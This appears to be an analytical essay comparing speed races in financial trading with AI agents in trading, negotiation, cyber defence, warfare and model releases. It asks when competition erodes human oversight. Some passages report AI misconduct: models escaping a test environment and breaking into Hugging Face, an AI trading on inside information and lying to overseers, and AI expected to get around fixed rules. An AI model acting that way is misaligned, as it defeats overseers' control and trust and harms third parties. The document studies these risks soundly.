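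Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, on a technical standard for purchases that agents make. It is an industry standard, not a law. Bansal and colleagues describe it as relying on cryptographically signed "mandates", which can serve as evidence of what the customer authorised. How much the customer has approved would depend on the mandate's terms. A customer who signs a mandate for a particular flight at a particular price has approved that purchase, but if she signs one for any flight under $300, the agent chooses the flight.

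## Where the comparison between trading and AI agents holds and where it fails

A $300 ceiling on a flight works much like a broker's limit on the size of an order. Someone sets it in advance, and a computer applies it without asking again. But trading firms gave up checks under particular conditions, and AI agents may not face the same ones. Five conditions mattered in trading:

1. The first to arrive takes the whole prize. When nine firms chase one stale quote, eight get nothing.
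2. Rivals finish closer together than a check takes. Races in London ended long before anyone could have read an order.
3. A rival can skip the check. Clients with naked access did so until a rule bound every American broker.
4. Part of the harm from skipping it falls on others. If an unchecked order ruins a client and then its broker, the firms they owe lose money too.
5. Simple automatic limits can stand in for a person's judgment, at least for catching mistakes of price and size.

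The other conditions push firms to drop a check, while automatic limits determine how much safety they lose by dropping it. The most dangerous case would be one where competition forces firms to drop human approval and no simple limit can replace it.

| | First takes all | Rivals closer than a human check | Rival can skip the check | Harm to others | Simple limits work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
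| Agents that trade | Sometimes | Often | Human approval, yes; a broker's tests, no | Yes, in simulations | Mostly |
| Agents that buy and negotiate | Mostly, in one simulation | Probably | Yes | Limited | For price |
| Cyber attack and defence | Often | Unclear | Yes | Yes | For some defences |
| Software and research | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Most of these entries are inferences rather than measurements.

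### Agents that trade

The programs that win microsecond races follow rules that engineers built into chips. An agent that took one second to get an answer from a language model would be 100,000 times too slow for a ten-microsecond race. According to Goldstein (2026), in remarks published by the European Central Bank, AI agents make their own decisions, unlike earlier trading algorithms.

Agents are more likely to compete over how quickly they can understand a document. An article in Lawfare cites evidence from how American share prices respond to the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings. Since 2017, the direction prices move in the first 15 seconds after publication has more consistently matched their direction over 15 minutes. The timing doesn't prove that language models caused the change. If they did, a person could still approve a trade within 15 seconds, but would have to trust the agent's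 reading of the minutes.

Skipping human approval is easy. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system that trades around the clock, without supervision, on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An agent trading American shares would still face its broker's automatic tests. Large institutions seem to be moving more slowly. CNA quotes an April 2026 assessment by a Bank of England committee that the financial system had not yet adopted agents in a way that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could grow rapidly. Human traders, who have an obvious interest in the outcome, also expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue, according to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

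The harm to others could be large if many agents react alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) put agents running on three language models into simulated markets and showed them false news. After a hoax press release about the company Emulex, 200 agents crashed the market in 92 percent of runs. Fake news barely affected the same market without agents.

In another test, which involved no hoax, a large sale lowered the price by 2.6 percent. Agents running on a DeepSeek model started selling too once they were losing money, and with 300 of them the fall became a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. Agents running on Google's Gemini bought some of the shares as the price fell, but 800 of them still caused a crash in 92 percent of runs. Agents running on a third model, Luna, didn't trade on price changes alone and made no difference.

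The choice of model matters a great deal, and a simulation can't show how many agents of each kind a real market would contain. Hard limits on the agents, combined with a second safeguard called a "fast path", stopped them from causing or deepening crashes, which is good evidence that limits can still work when the trader is an AI agent. Such limits may do less against deliberate manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who follow price trends, possibly with orders of ordinary size.

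### Agents that buy and negotiate

In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues treat high-frequency trading as a warning. They expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which AI assistants bargain with each other faster and faster to get their users better deals. They say real-time human oversight will often be impossible because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant.

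In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. If the room goes to the first assistant to book it, the example shares the most important feature of a race for a stale quote. But in the paper the assistants bid, and the one that gives way receives compensation in a virtual currency. A higher bid then beats an earlier one, much as in a batch auction. An assistant with more computing power may bargain faster and try more offers, but a slower one can still win by offering more.

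Replying first was an advantage in the simulated restaurant market described earlier. But if a restaurant owner's agent offers a meal below cost, the owner bears most of the loss, so the owner has a stronger reason to set sensible limits than a thinly capitalised broker has. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about losses spreading. If agents come to handle a large part of the economy, a crash among them could harm people who never used one. They suggest partly separating the agents' markets from the rest of the economy, for example by giving agents their own currency.

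### Cyber attack and defence

When an attacker and a defender both know about a flaw in a program, the outcome may depend on who acts first. The defender is like a market maker trying to cancel a stale quote, but losing one race can cost far more than $125. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Danielsson (2026) says the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one weak point while the defender has to cover all of them.

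An attacker can also wait, and Danielsson points out that a patient one will strike when markets are already under stress and the damage will be greatest. A person therefore has plenty of time to approve the attack, but the defender has to respond whenever it comes, and as fast as the intruder moves. Attackers would ignore a rule requiring everyone to wait for approval, so it would slow only those who comply.

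In July 2026, two models escaped their environment during an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had run the test without the automatic filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The breach shows that agents can do serious harm without a person directing them, but it isn't evidence that competition over speed removes checks.

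Some defensive actions suit automatic rules. If a program cuts one suspicious computer off from the network and the alarm was false, someone can reconnect it an hour later. Shutting down a bank's payments is riskier. Danielsson warns that in a stressed market, people may take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent, so a mistaken defence could start the panic that an attacker wanted.

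### Software and research

People who review AI-written code struggle with the volume of work rather than with pressure to beat competitors. Researchers compete to publish first, but generally over weeks or months, so they will seldom lose the credit by spending an extra day on checking.

That could change if research agents had to compete for shared resources. Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents paying each other for access to scientific tools and data, with decisions made much faster than funding bodies make them now. If a laboratory gave its only free machine to whichever agent asked first, the agents would have a reason to race. The laboratory could avoid this by comparing proposals once a day.

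Automatic tests can show that a program still gives the right answers to known questions, but they help much less in deciding whether to believe a research result. People may rely on a bad result before anyone notices the error.

### Checking an order and checking a plan

Five items fully describe an order: the account, the security, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price. A computer can apply a $50,000 ceiling to the purchase in the first section by multiplying 500 by $20.02 and comparing the result with the ceiling, without any information about why the client wants the shares.

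Suppose instead that a company tells an agent to cut its data storage bill by a fifth. The agent plans to:

1. List the files that nobody has opened for a year.
2. Copy them to a cheaper supplier.
3. Delete the originals.
4. Cancel the old contract.

The agent may have permission for every step, but deleting the originals is still disastrous if the copies are incomplete or the law requires the company to keep the originals. A cap on deletions per minute would slow the damage without revealing the mistake. No one can list all the bad plans beforehand, because an agent that chooses from 20 possible commands at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion sequences to choose from.

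Simple limits also miss some bad orders. A purchase based on inside information, for example, can have a normal price and size. Danielsson describes an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI system, told to obey securities law and maximise profits, traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. Knight Capital's router was faulty, but its fault did not involve getting around its limits. Danielsson expects AI systems to find ways around fixed rules, for example by taking on debt in a form that the rules don't count as debt.

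A company can instead limit what an agent can affect. The storage agent could work on a copy of the files, or move them to a folder that keeps everything for 90 days before deleting it. Advisor Perspectives (2026) takes a fairly calm view of trading agents for similar reasons: regulators can test them in simulated markets, demand information about their objectives and trading limits, and rely on automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A second AI system can also check plans for danger. Unlike a working $50,000 limit, which blocks every $60,000 order, it relies on judgment and will sometimes be wrong, as the automatic check on coding agents was.

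People may review plans better than single commands, judging by the rejection rates for Claude Code. If a task takes 200 commands, approving each in two seconds takes nearly seven minutes, while reading the plan carefully might take two. However, an agent may have to change its plan when a step fails, and the approval covers only the plan the person saw.

Trading also has ways to limit the damage afterwards. An exchange can sometimes cancel trades, and a halt stops everyone at once, so no firm falls behind by waiting. Danielsson cautions, though, that AI systems' reactions to circuit breakers could amplify price swings. The Bank of England is researching kill switches for AI agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A kill switch wouldn't recall an email or restore a deleted file. Files would still be lost if it stopped the storage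 agent after the agent had deleted the originals but before it found that the copies were incomplete.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

The best-known comparison with trading comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. According to AI and Faith's review of his book *Army of None*, he compares these weapons to trading because both involve "high-speed adversarial interactions in complex, uncontrolled environments".

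Scharre argues that if one country's weapons react faster, its rivals become less secure and automate more of their own, until fighting moves too quickly for people to direct each action. Opposing systems might then react to each other and escalate into what he calls a flash war before political leaders could stop them, much as trading programs can drive prices down in a flash crash.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s because people can't respond in time. He expects machines to take over larger parts of a battle gradually, perhaps over several decades, while commanders give general directions like a coach on the sidelines.

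Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the comparison fails because markets have a regulator who can force competitors to cooperate, while countries have to reach agreements themselves. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) adds that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that pause trading. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by contrast, urges military leaders to learn from the safeguards that financial regulators adopted after the flash crash of May 2010. An army can build pauses into its own systems, but its enemy may keep shooting during them.

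The 2010 crash is also weaker evidence about competition than these comparisons imply. Tomašev and colleagues say automated trading is thought to have triggered it, while the Center says only that unexpected behaviour by algorithms made it worse. Studies of smaller crashes, described earlier, mostly pointed to large orders or a shortage of standing offers. None of this shows that firms would have prevented the crash by moving more slowly.

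Simple limits are also not enough to determine when a weapon should hold back. Scharre says people can follow an ambiguous instruction such as "use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war". In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A rule to retaliate against any confirmed launch would have required a mistaken retaliation if the system's report had counted as confirmation. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, replied that today's language models might be able to weigh the stakes and the context as Petrov did. Scharre acknowledged that AI systems might come to understand the consequences but preferred to be cautious.

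Crootof (2018) objects to analogies for autonomous weapons in general, in a section headed "Analogies Are Misleading" whose examples include child soldiers and animals used in war. Trading seems a more useful comparison, but only for explaining why rivals might automate when none of them wants to. It is a poor guide to the laws of war, because money can usually compensate for a bad trade.

### Faster financial crises

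Danielsson, drawing on work with Andreas Uthemann, writes about how a bank decides, when a shock hits, whether to keep lending and holding its investments or to sell and withdraw its money. The first bank to sell gets the best prices, and the last may go bankrupt. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold quickly and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura lost $2.87 billion.

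When Archegos collapsed, people at the banks decided when to sell, so the reward for selling first existed without AI. Danielsson expects AI to shorten such crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A person could approve one decision to sell within ten minutes, which might be soon enough in a crisis lasting hours. In a crisis lasting minutes, a bank that waits for approval could be the last to sell. Central banks have the same problem, because people organise their emergency lending. Danielsson thinks an AI system will be more likely to sell if it predicts that this lending will come too late.

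Selling first also hurts other banks by pushing prices down, and a limit on each sale would do little to stop the fall if every bank sold at once. Danielsson expects many banks to use the same few models, which would make simultaneous selling more likely. But he also says the models will steady the market if they hold or buy. In either case, speed makes the decision harder to reverse.

### Racing to release a model

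People also use "AI race" for companies and countries trying to release or adopt new systems before their rivals. When US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into military systems, he predicted a race in which "speed wins", according to Lawfare. This race lasts months or years, so testers have time to read and think. A company that delays a model by three weeks may lose customers, but it can still sell it afterwards.

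With AI agents, as in trading, a rival can skip the tests, and outsiders may suffer if a system fails. A rule that binds everyone could therefore help here too, though no national regulator can bind foreign competitors. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments are wrong to give up safety rules in the hope of dominating AI. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards to get ahead may not stay ahead for long.

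Scharre treats the rush to field new systems separately from the speed of battle, and his example doesn't involve AI. Because of schedule pressure, the program developing the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline.
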